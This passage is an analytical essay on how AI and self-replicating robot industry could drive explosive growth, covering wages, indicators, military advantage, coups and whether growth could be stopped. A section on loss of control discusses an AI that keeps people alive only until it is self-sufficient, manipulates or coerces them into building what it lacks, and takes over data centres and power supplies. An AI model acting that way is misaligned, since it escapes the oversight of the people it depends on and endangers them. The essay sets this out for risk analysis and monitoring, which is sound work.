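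Land and natural resources could limit growth more generally, since machines can't make more of them. Land and resources earn less than 5% of income today. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if this share stayed at 5%, long-run growth would equal the rate of technical progress divided by 0.05. Progress of 1% a year would then support growth of 20%, compared with about 1.5% when labour is the scarce input. Without technical progress, growth would eventually stop. Binder's rates could therefore last for a number of doublings, but not indefinitely.

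Construction time matters more in a fast economy because capital tied up in a half-finished factory could have been multiplying elsewhere. Suppose machines that started work at once would allow growth at a rate *a*, but each has to wait *τ* years. The growth rate *g* then satisfies

*g* = *a* × e^(−*gτ*)

With *a* at 0.8 and a wait of one year, *g* is 0.49. The loss is limited because waiting reduces growth less when growth is slower. Most large factories take one or two years to build, but Tesla finished its Shanghai plant in 168 days. The average piece of capital waits about half the construction time, since builders install some of it near the end. In Binder's full model, with an average wait of two years for buildings and five weeks for equipment, growth is still 0.48, with a doubling time of about 17 months.

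People will also want to consume some of what the machines make. Binder calculates that an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months, and so would the goods and services reaching people. He expects the reinvested share to be higher than half, because countries and companies that consumed more would fall behind rivals that consumed less. Income would also shift from workers to owners, and people who live mostly off capital currently save more of their income. Saving rates are hard to predict in a world so different from ours, but even a low rate would slow growth rather than prevent it.

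### Who would buy the output?

If machines do all the work, workers earn no wages and can't buy what the machines make. Alex Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, illustrates the problem with an island where 100 workers gather fish and coconuts using tools that belong to ten owners. Each owner wants at most ten fish and ten coconuts a day. Once machines do all the gathering, the workers have no income. The owners want only 200 items a day in total, so most of the machines' capacity of 10,000 goes unused.

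His numerical example starts with an output of 100, of which workers receive 60% and owners the rest. Workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20 cents, so the weighted average is 62 cents. Another 38 units of spending don't depend on income, so output is 38 / (1 − 0.62) = 100. Then AI cuts the workers' share to 5%. The average falls to 23.5 cents, while lower prices raise the spending that doesn't depend on income only to 40. Output drops to 40 / (1 − 0.235), or about 52.

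This version leaves out investment, so demand falls by whatever the owners save. When Imas adds investment, the island has to invest more than half of its output to keep it at 100. He considers that unrealistic unless there are many more profitable investments. Binder's economy would have them, because a machine that can replace itself in about a year is an extremely profitable investment. Owners who had all the fish they wanted could spend their income on more machines, so the firms that made machines would have customers.

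The objection is therefore much stronger against AI that replaces workers without helping to build machines, because such AI would cut wages without creating a new use for the owners' savings. Imas doubts that output would shrink even then, since people keep finding new things to want and governments would probably redistribute income first.

Shops could still lose customers while machine makers prospered. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026) models a local economy in which firms that automate reduce what workers can spend nearby, and the smaller market encourages other firms to automate. Spending by owners only partly offsets this, as long as they spend a smaller share of their income locally than workers do. Suppose demand from outside the area is 100, wages are 50, and firms keep 60% of their sales before paying wages. If workers spend 80% of their income locally and owners spend nothing locally,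 automating all the jobs shrinks the market from 140 to 100. If owners spend 20% locally, it shrinks from about 148 to about 114. The market could avoid this loss if displaced workers quickly found other local jobs.

Owners would presumably want something besides machines eventually. Binder points out that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times the world's present physical output, so human wants alone could absorb over three doublings of output. But most of the people with those wants would need an income from somewhere other than work. Cheap factory goods wouldn't fully solve this problem. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) emphasises that when such goods get cheaper, people spend part of the savings on things nobody can reproduce, such as well-placed land, and access to those depends on who owns them.

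### Machines that make machines and machines that do research

Binder's machines multiply without getting better. AI might also do research that improves them, and the 2025 revision of Trammell and Korinek's review examines the two effects separately. If machines can fully replace people in production, output is

*Y* = *AK* + *BL*

where *K* is the number of machines, *L* the number of workers, *B* what each worker produces, and *A* the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. With *A* constant, the stock of machines grows exponentially. If research raises *A*, growth itself speeds up, and the stock might double in one year and triple in the next.

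Research has a less certain effect when production still needs people. Past data for the whole economy suggest that it takes about eight times as much research effort to double technology. Suppose that technology doubles and computers do all the research. Output doubles, and so does the computing that society can afford for research, which eventually raises technology by another 26%. That leads to a further 8%, and the gains keep shrinking, so technology approaches a limit of about 2.8 times its starting level.

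Research has given much better returns in some fields. In semiconductors, doubling the research effort seems to have multiplied chip efficiency by about 32, not counting help from other industries. Returns in software may also be high enough to keep the loop accelerating. But a large population of AI researchers might run short of experiments and of data from real factories, which grow only as fast as the economy. Trammell and Korinek therefore find that automating production reliably raises growth, while automating research alone might have a moderate or an explosive effect.

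Automated research could still come first and bring about the rest. By one estimate, Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could have run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world, if software had been as capable and efficient as a brain. That capacity was doubling about every ten months. *The industrial explosion* explains that factories would follow more slowly because a developer can run millions of copies of a new AI system at once, while even a perfect robot design would take years to turn into millions of robots.

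This favours net production over matching human workers as a sign of lasting growth. AI that matched human scientists would be a good reason to expect automated factories soon, but without those factories its economic effect might fade.

### Why wages might rise and then fall

Machines have so far made most workers more valuable. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), the economist Robin Hanson explained why that might last for a long time and then reverse. Jobs depend on one another, so when a computer does the accounts cheaply, a firm can afford more engineers and salespeople, and their wages rise. But computers also compete with people who could do the same job, and as computers get cheaper, they take over more jobs. Once few jobs are left for people, this competition lowers wages more than the machines' help raises them.

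In Hanson's simplest model, the growth rate is

(*a* + *αn* + *γp*) / (1 − *β* − *γ*)

General technology improves by 1% a year (*a*), the population grows by 1.5% (*n*), and computer prices fall at a continuous rate of about 35% (*p*), so they halve every two years. Labour has a weight of 0.25 in production (*α*), computers 0.02 (*γ*) and other capital 0.5 (*β*). With these values, the economy grows by 4.3% a year. When computers can do every job, labour's weight passes to them, so *α* becomes zero, *γ* becomes 0.27 and growth rises to 45% a year.

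At that point no employer would pay a person more than a machine costs for the same work. Wages would halve every two years along with computer prices, so a job that paid $30 an hour would pay less than $1 after ten years. People who owned a constant share of the machines could still become much richer. If owners wanted enough human services to keep labour's weight at 0.05, wages would rise with output, and the economy would double every 27 months instead of every 18.

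Hanson's 45% is close to Binder's figures, but Hanson's growth depends on computers continuing to get cheaper, while Binder holds technology fixed and lets machines build more machines. Because the mechanisms differ, the agreement is weaker support for either number than it looks.

Trammell and Korinek leave open whether wages would rise or fall. Total wages equal output times labour's share. If that share fell from 60% to 6%, total wages would double if output grew 20-fold and halve if it grew fivefold. Robots with different strengths from people would resemble immigrants with different skills, who may lower pay in some occupations while raising the total that existing workers earn. If robots could do exactly the same work as people, wages would stagnate.

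Wages could also fall if investors found robots a better investment than tools for workers. A builder whose firm spent its whole budget on robots would become less productive as his excavator aged. Scarce land could also lower wages. If land keeps 5% of income and technical progress improves only the machines, Trammell and Korinek's formula implies that wages rise as long as the elasticity of substitution between people and machines is below 20, which is 40 times the typical estimate for today's economy. But wages would fall towards zero if machines were perfect substitutes for people, and nobody knows how close to that they would become.

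### What an economist should watch

The two criteria direct attention to different statistics.

| | Human parity | Net production |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Wages, unemployment, moves between occupations | Hours of human work per new robot |
| Output | Price and volume of services such as legal advice | Electricity, metals and machine tools |
| Income | Labour's share | Share of output reinvested; rents on land |

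*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) covers nearly everything on the first list. It models how AI that automates cognitive work would affect GDP, labour's share of income, wages, unemployment and the movement of workers between jobs from 2026 to 2030. These measures are sensible if AI mostly replaces office workers. In the mildest of the paper's three scenarios, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030 and barely changes unemployment.

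Binder expects investors to compete for machinery and builders as soon as robots can do physical work. The prices of goods would rise at first, idle plants would reopen, and factories might employ more people than before. An economist who watched only jobs and wages during this industrial boom would conclude that automation had stalled, even though the stock of machines that would later replace those workers was growing faster than ever.

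Electricity use would be more informative, because doubling in 4.3 years means growing about 17% a year, far too fast to mistake for an ordinary boom. Data centres could cause some of the increase, so it would help to count the power used by mines, smelters and factories separately. Orders for machine tools should rise earlier, because they have the furthest to grow. If the share of output that is reinvested rose from a fifth towards a half, that would show that owners had found a way to use more machines without having to find workers.

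GDP is a poor guide to either criterion. Trammell told Epoch AI that "real GDP is not a quantity", and the measure works especially badly when new goods appear. Binder avoids it because making machines very cheaply would disrupt the prices that statisticians use to add different goods together. For example, robot output could grow a hundredfold while the price of each robot fell by 99%, leaving total spending on robots unchanged.

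Land rents would show whether growth was approaching a natural limit, because rents should soar if machines multiplied and land became scarcer. *Explosive growth from substitution* describes data in which rents stayed nearly flat during the Industrial Revolution, even though population, wages and capital all grew quickly. Rents probably stayed flat because coal and steam power had made the economy less dependent on farmland. Flat rents in a robot boom might similarly mean that producers were finding substitutes for land.

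These statistics may give little warning of the change. Trammell and Korinek find little sign of it in current data, but they point out that a transformation led by AI research would probably leave few traces in the economy until shortly before it happened.

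## What each criterion implies for military power, politics and loss of control

Governments, like economists, may get little warning of the change. The criterion they choose affects where they look for it and how long they have to respond.

### What a government would watch, and when

A government that expects AI to transform the world by matching human workers will mostly watch AI developers. It will track what the newest models can do, how many chips the data centres hold, how fast research is going and how many people are losing office jobs. Research speed is probably the most important, because faster research could make the other changes happen sooner. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development, according to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026). "Leading" means that Claude can complete most of a task from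 a high-level prompt while people supervise.

This figure measures Claude's share of the research work, not how much faster the research goes. If Claude did its 26% instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only about 35% faster (1/0.74 ≈ 1.35). A regulator would also need to know how much sooner projects finish.

Under the net-production criterion, a government would watch robot factories, mines, power stations, chip plants and chip-equipment makers. These take years to build and are hard to hide. The government would also want to know which country started first, because the advantage of an early start compounds.

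Governments would have much less time to respond to software progress. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman, an independent researcher, suggests that AI capabilities might go from doubling every year to doubling every three months, or every month, once AI does the research. If a government needs 18 months to pass and enforce a law, capabilities would grow 2.8-fold in that time at the yearly rate and 64-fold at the three-month rate. Shulman therefore thinks governments that may want to regulate AI chips should arrange years in advance to track them.

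A government that watched only robots could miss its best chance to regulate research. Watching only models could lead it to misjudge industrial power, because the country with the best AI may not be the one that builds the most machines. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast from the Oxford research institute Forethought, discusses whether authoritarian states might lose the race to AGI but still win the race to industrial dominance.

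### Military strength without a large population

Binder argues that automated industry would make military strength no longer depend on population. An economy run by machines would need no defence workers and fewer and fewer soldiers. A small country with such an economy could field more firepower than a much more populous country without one, and he thinks many countries have enough raw materials to build such an economy.

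Suppose a country has a hundredth of its rival's population and industry. If its machines doubled in number every year while the rival's stayed the same, its industry would match the rival's in less than seven years (log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6). Its human population could not grow fast enough to close the gap in that time.

Shulman suggests that drones without human operators could be as small as insects and number hundreds or thousands for every person on Earth. He also suggests that a country with enough industry could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile, or send tiny machines behind enemy lines to find and sabotage nuclear weapons. He thinks a country one or two years behind might then be "no contest", because its rival could disarm it without heavy casualties on either side.

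He also expects natural resources to replace population as the basis of power. Most of the sunlight that reaches Earth falls on the oceans and Antarctica, so a country could greatly expand its energy supply without invading anyone. It could do the same in space. If its machines doubled 12 times in a year, it would have 4,096 times as many, and they might occupy the Moon and the asteroids before anyone else arrived. Other countries could later acquire equally good technology and still lack the resources to catch up.

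Shulman's main historical example concerns the quality of weapons more than their quantity. In the First Gulf War, he says, the casualty ratio was in the hundreds to one or higher, largely because the coalition had guided munitions that reliably hit their targets. Those munitions came from better research and engineering. AI that matched the best weapons designers might therefore change the balance of power before robots could make more robots, so a defence ministry has reason to watch laboratories as well as factories.

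### What a two-year lead is worth

Binder points out that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. If two countries begin with equal industries and grow at the same rate, the leader produces 2^(*L*/*T*) times as much as the other, where *L* is the length of the lead and *T* is the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Leader's output compared with the follower's, after a two-year lead |
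|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.4 times |
| 3 years | 1.6 times |
| 1 year | 4 times |
| 6 months | 16 times |
| 1 month | About 17 million times |

Binder gives a doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output. At that rate, the same two-year lead would put the leader ahead by a factor of about 2.3. Shulman thinks doubling times of a month may eventually be possible. A two-year lead would then amount to a factor of 17 million, though the leader would run out of natural resources long before reaching it. Much of the disagreement about whether a short lead would be decisive is about how fast the economy would double.

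With steady doubling, the leader stays four times ahead and never pulls further away. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers the case in which growth speeds up as output rises:

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

Here *Y*₀ is a country's initial output and *k* sets how strongly output feeds back into growth. Larger economies accelerate sooner. If the leader starts out four times as large as its rival, it will be seven times as large halfway to the date when the formula gives it infinite output, and 31 times as large nine-tenths of the way there. A country's growth would accelerate this way only if research kept improving its machines.

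Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. Countries that trade with one another grow somewhat like a single economy, so a country with 25% of world output, roughly America's share, couldn't outgrow the other 75% if they formed a bloc. To do that, it would need more than half of world output. It would pass that threshold if its output grew fourfold relative to everyone else's, which would raise its share from 25% to 57%. America and its allies together already produce more than half.

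But leaving the world economy would be expensive. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Forethought imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third, which would leave each country's share of world output unchanged. If only the leading country suffered this loss and its output then doubled every year, it would need 19 months to recover, and its two-year lead would shrink to five months.

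The objection Forethought takes most seriously is that followers can copy what the leader had to discover, as Japan and China did during their periods of rapid growth. When companies sell access to their models, competitors can train on the output, and it is hard to stop a rival from buying a robot and taking it apart. The leader's own companies would also spread the technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside America, so American AI might well instruct German workers in German factories, and the robots they build would be in Germany. If copying reduced a two-year lead to six months, the factor of four would fall to 1.4.

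A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects leaks and spying to decline sharply once AI systems do the sensitive research, because no human would know the secrets. On that view, even a small nation could outgrow everyone else with a lead of years, or perhaps months. Such secrecy is plausible for research that stays inside a data centre, but much less so for products the country wants to sell.

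The commenter's prediction assumes that nobody attacks the leader or imposes a very strong embargo, and Forethought also leaves out military intervention. But a government that expects to be four times weaker in two years has a reason to attack, or threaten to, while it is still strong, and the first automated factories would be few and easy to find.

Four times the production wouldn't protect the leader from nuclear missiles that the rival already has. Suppose the rival has 1,000 missiles and the leader wants 1,000 interceptors for each, or a million in total. If the leader can make 1,000 interceptors this year and doubles its output annually, it will take about ten years to reach a million a year. Shulman's claim that a country one or two years behind would be helpless therefore holds only if output doubles much faster or the leader has a new kind of weapon. At Binder's growth rates, a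 two-year lead looks valuable but not decisive.

### Rulers who need neither taxpayers nor soldiers

Automation could also change the balance of power within countries. Binder argues that governments have answered to citizens partly because they needed them to pay taxes and serve as soldiers. He fears that AI could make citizens unnecessary, as engines did with working horses and cavalry. He writes that full automation "could make every state a petrostate". Rulers who live on oil revenue can already ignore their people, and often do.

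The oil comparison may understate the danger, because even oil-rich rulers need human guards, and a robot army would lack a human army's family ties to protesters. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson explains how relying on people has limited military rule. Soldiers belong to the society they control, and it is hard to govern people who increasingly refuse to cooperate. After one coup in Ghana, dissatisfaction became so widespread that the military handed power back to a more democratic government.

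In another way, the comparison overstates the danger. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Oil money seems to do more harm where institutions are already weak, so democracies that automate might keep their elections and courts. If ordinary people owned much of the machinery, governments would still need to tax its earnings, contrary to Binder's assumption that citizens would stop paying taxes. This would protect citizens only as long as the government respected their property, which would depend on who controls the army.

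Shulman gives the best reply in the second part of his interview with 80,000 Hours. Human soldiers have a duty to refuse illegal orders, and engineers could build machines that refuse them too. He thinks rival political factions should examine the machines together and agree on their principles, preferably by a large majority. The machines would also have to resist illegal reprogramming, because a would-be dictator could otherwise remove their loyalty to the constitution before giving an illegal order.

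If this worked, an automated army might be harder to use for a coup than a human one, since threats and bribes wouldn't work on it. But it would be difficult to get right, because machines that resist illegal reprogramming might also resist a legitimate government trying to correct a fault, and someone has to decide which attempts are legal. *How to make the future better* proposes a simpler precaution, buying military AI from several suppliers so that no single one can control the whole force. It also recommends limiting uses of AI that would help a coup, and making credible promises to share the benefits of AI.

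This danger could begin before either criterion is met. A ruler could buy enough robots to police a capital city while people still did most of the country's work, and long before robots could build one another. A better measure would be how many people must cooperate for a government to stay in power against everyone else's wishes.

### How AI could gain power while it still needs people

Cotra pointed out in her Planned Obsolescence post that an AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would also destroy itself. An AI that wanted to survive would therefore have a reason to keep people alive until it could replace them.

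This reasoning applies only to an AI that wants to survive and understands what it depends on, such as the power stations that supply its chips. An AI could still cause a catastrophe by mistake or by pursuing a goal that didn't require its own survival, and a person could still use AI to build a weapon.

An AI's dependence on people wouldn't protect everyone either. Suppose AI systems needed 50 million people, about 0.6% of humanity, to sustain them. Those workers would need farmers, doctors and many others, so the total would be higher, but it could still leave out most people.

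Cotra thinks AI could become self-sufficient by manipulating or coercing people into building what it lacks, perhaps in secret. She also finds it plausible that AI could take over the world and stay in control while still relying on people for important physical tasks. Human dictators similarly rely on other people to grow their food and repair their tanks, but can stay in power as long as enough people obey and the rest can't organise against them.

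An AI that tried to take over in the near future would therefore leave signs that a government could watch for. Cotra expects it to try to depend less on people, for example by gaining influence over data centres, power supplies or robot factories. Investigators might notice unexplained payments to contractors, or purchases of equipment that no human manager had wanted. These signs could appear long before the AI was self-sufficient, and Cotra warns against waiting until then to adopt measures to align and control AI.

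### Harms that could come before either threshold

AI could do serious damage without meeting either criterion. Human parity requires reliability across many tasks, and net production requires a lasting surplus, whereas an attacker may need only one success. A system that broke into an electricity company once in every 1,000 attempts would be too unreliable for most jobs, but if the attempts were independent, 1,000 of them would give it a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63).

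The American government has already acted on this difference. Binder reports that it temporarily placed export controls on Claude Fable 5, days after the model's release, because of its hacking abilities. He doesn't consider current systems close to AGI. The controls show that officials were worried and aren't evidence of actual harm. But officials evidently didn't think they could wait for AI that matched people in all areas.

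New weapons could also arrive before AI matches human workers in every job. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human researchers could bring new bioweapons, drone swarms and other destructive technologies in quick succession. Such AI would not need to match people in nursing, sales or building work, and people could still build the weapons. Shulman raises the possibility that bioweapons could be very effective for a time before defences caught up.

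Speed would be dangerous in itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the twentieth century happening ten times faster. In their scenario, the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Shulman similarly imagines the whole Industrial Revolution falling between two elections, so that a prime minister chosen in 1800 would still be in office today.

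80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* explains that a loop in which AI improves AI can gradually stop when it meets other constraints. The loop could still produce a dangerous weapon before then.

A government therefore can't assume AI is safe just because it hasn't reached either threshold. A model might be able to help someone design a pathogen even while robots still depend on people for motors and chips, so the two risks need separate tests.

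### Could people stop the growth once it had begun?

Gerald thought that self-amplifying growth would be impossible to stop. He compared AI at this stage to a nuclear weapon that is certain to explode because its chain reaction has started and too few neutrons are escaping to stop it.

Even a bomb's chain reaction stops. The Hiroshima bomb blew itself apart after splitting less than 2% of its uranium. Operators of nuclear power stations control their chain reactions with rods that absorb neutrons. They can do this because some of the neutrons appear seconds late, which slows the reaction enough for the equipment to respond. Generations of neutrons in a bomb are about a hundred-millionth of a second apart, while generations of robots would be months or years apart, so the power station is a better comparison.

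Gerald's other example was Covid, which kept spreading long after the danger was clear. But Shulman points out that people had contained earlier outbreaks of SARS and MERS. Gerald also allowed for exceptions. In *Self driving car bets* he left a 10% chance that investors would lose patience or revenue would stop growing, and elsewhere in the discussion he accepted that an immediate nuclear attack could stop AI at a later stage. His argument shows that growth compounds while conditions stay favourable, but whether people could change those conditions depends on what they would do.

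Binder's stronger argument is about competition. If one American state banned the robots, investors would build in a neighboring state. If America banned them and China didn't, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. If both agreed to stop, they would still have to prevent every other country from starting. Binder writes that "someone would say yes," since a country that broke the ban could become vastly richer within a few years.

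Shulman argues that past bans are a poor guide because the many countries that restricted nuclear power or genetically modified crops each lost little by doing so. France built many reactors but couldn't supply the whole world with electricity, and no country lost the Cold War because it had too few civilian reactors. But a small country that welcomed robots could build them for itself, then export them or expand into the oceans and space. He suggests the United Arab Emirates as a country that might do this.

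This is a good argument against relying on national regulation, but it assumes that any willing country could start. Such a country would at first need advanced chips, and the companies that make the chips and the equipment to produce them are in only a few countries. Those governments could withhold supplies from everyone else, as America and some of its partners already do with certain AI chips. Their control would weaken as other countries learned to make the equipment, so they could delay development for years but probably not stop it permanently.

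An agreement between the great powers would be more effective. Shulman concedes that it could slow growth significantly if it reduced each side's fear of falling behind. He thinks each side would dislike being militarily helpless more than it would like its rivals to be helpless, so a deal is possible.

Suppose, for example, that a government assigns a value of 5 to both sides holding back, 0 to both sides building, and −10 to being left behind. If it values pulling ahead at 8, it will build whatever its rival does, as Binder expects. If it values pulling ahead at 3, it will hold back as long as it trusts its rival to do the same. In that case, inspections could be enough to keep the agreement going.

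Inspectors might have enough time to find a hidden robot industry, depending on how fast it grew. If it began at a thousandth the size of the world's industry and doubled every year, it would take about ten years to reach the same size, and somebody would probably notice the electricity and metal it used long before then. If it doubled every month, it would take about ten months. An agreement that relies on inspections therefore looks feasible at Binder's rates and very difficult at Shulman's fastest ones. Inspecting software would be harder at any speed, because a research programme can grow without new buildings.

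War could also stop the growth, but it would do terrible harm. If the industry doubled every year, an attack that destroyed 90% of its machines would set it back by a little over three years. To stop it from growing, an enemy would have to destroy half of the machines every year, or repeatedly hit something the industry couldn't replace quickly, such as its chip plants. The threat of war could also motivate both sides to build faster, so it is as likely to start a race as to prevent one.

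Saturated demand is the gentlest way for growth to end. It could easily stop the growth of particular AI services, as Gerald expected. It is less likely to stop the growth of industry as a whole while governments compete, since a country with enough houses may still want more drones than its rival. If an agreement removed the fear of falling behind, people might decide after industry had doubled several times that they had enough.

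People could also halt production, by law or by a strike, as long as the machines needed them for even one essential task, such as repairing chip-making equipment. This would be true even if the machines were multiplying quickly. This check would disappear once AI was self-sufficient. It could fail much earlier if the remaining workers were few and easy to replace, or lived under a government that wanted the growth to continue.
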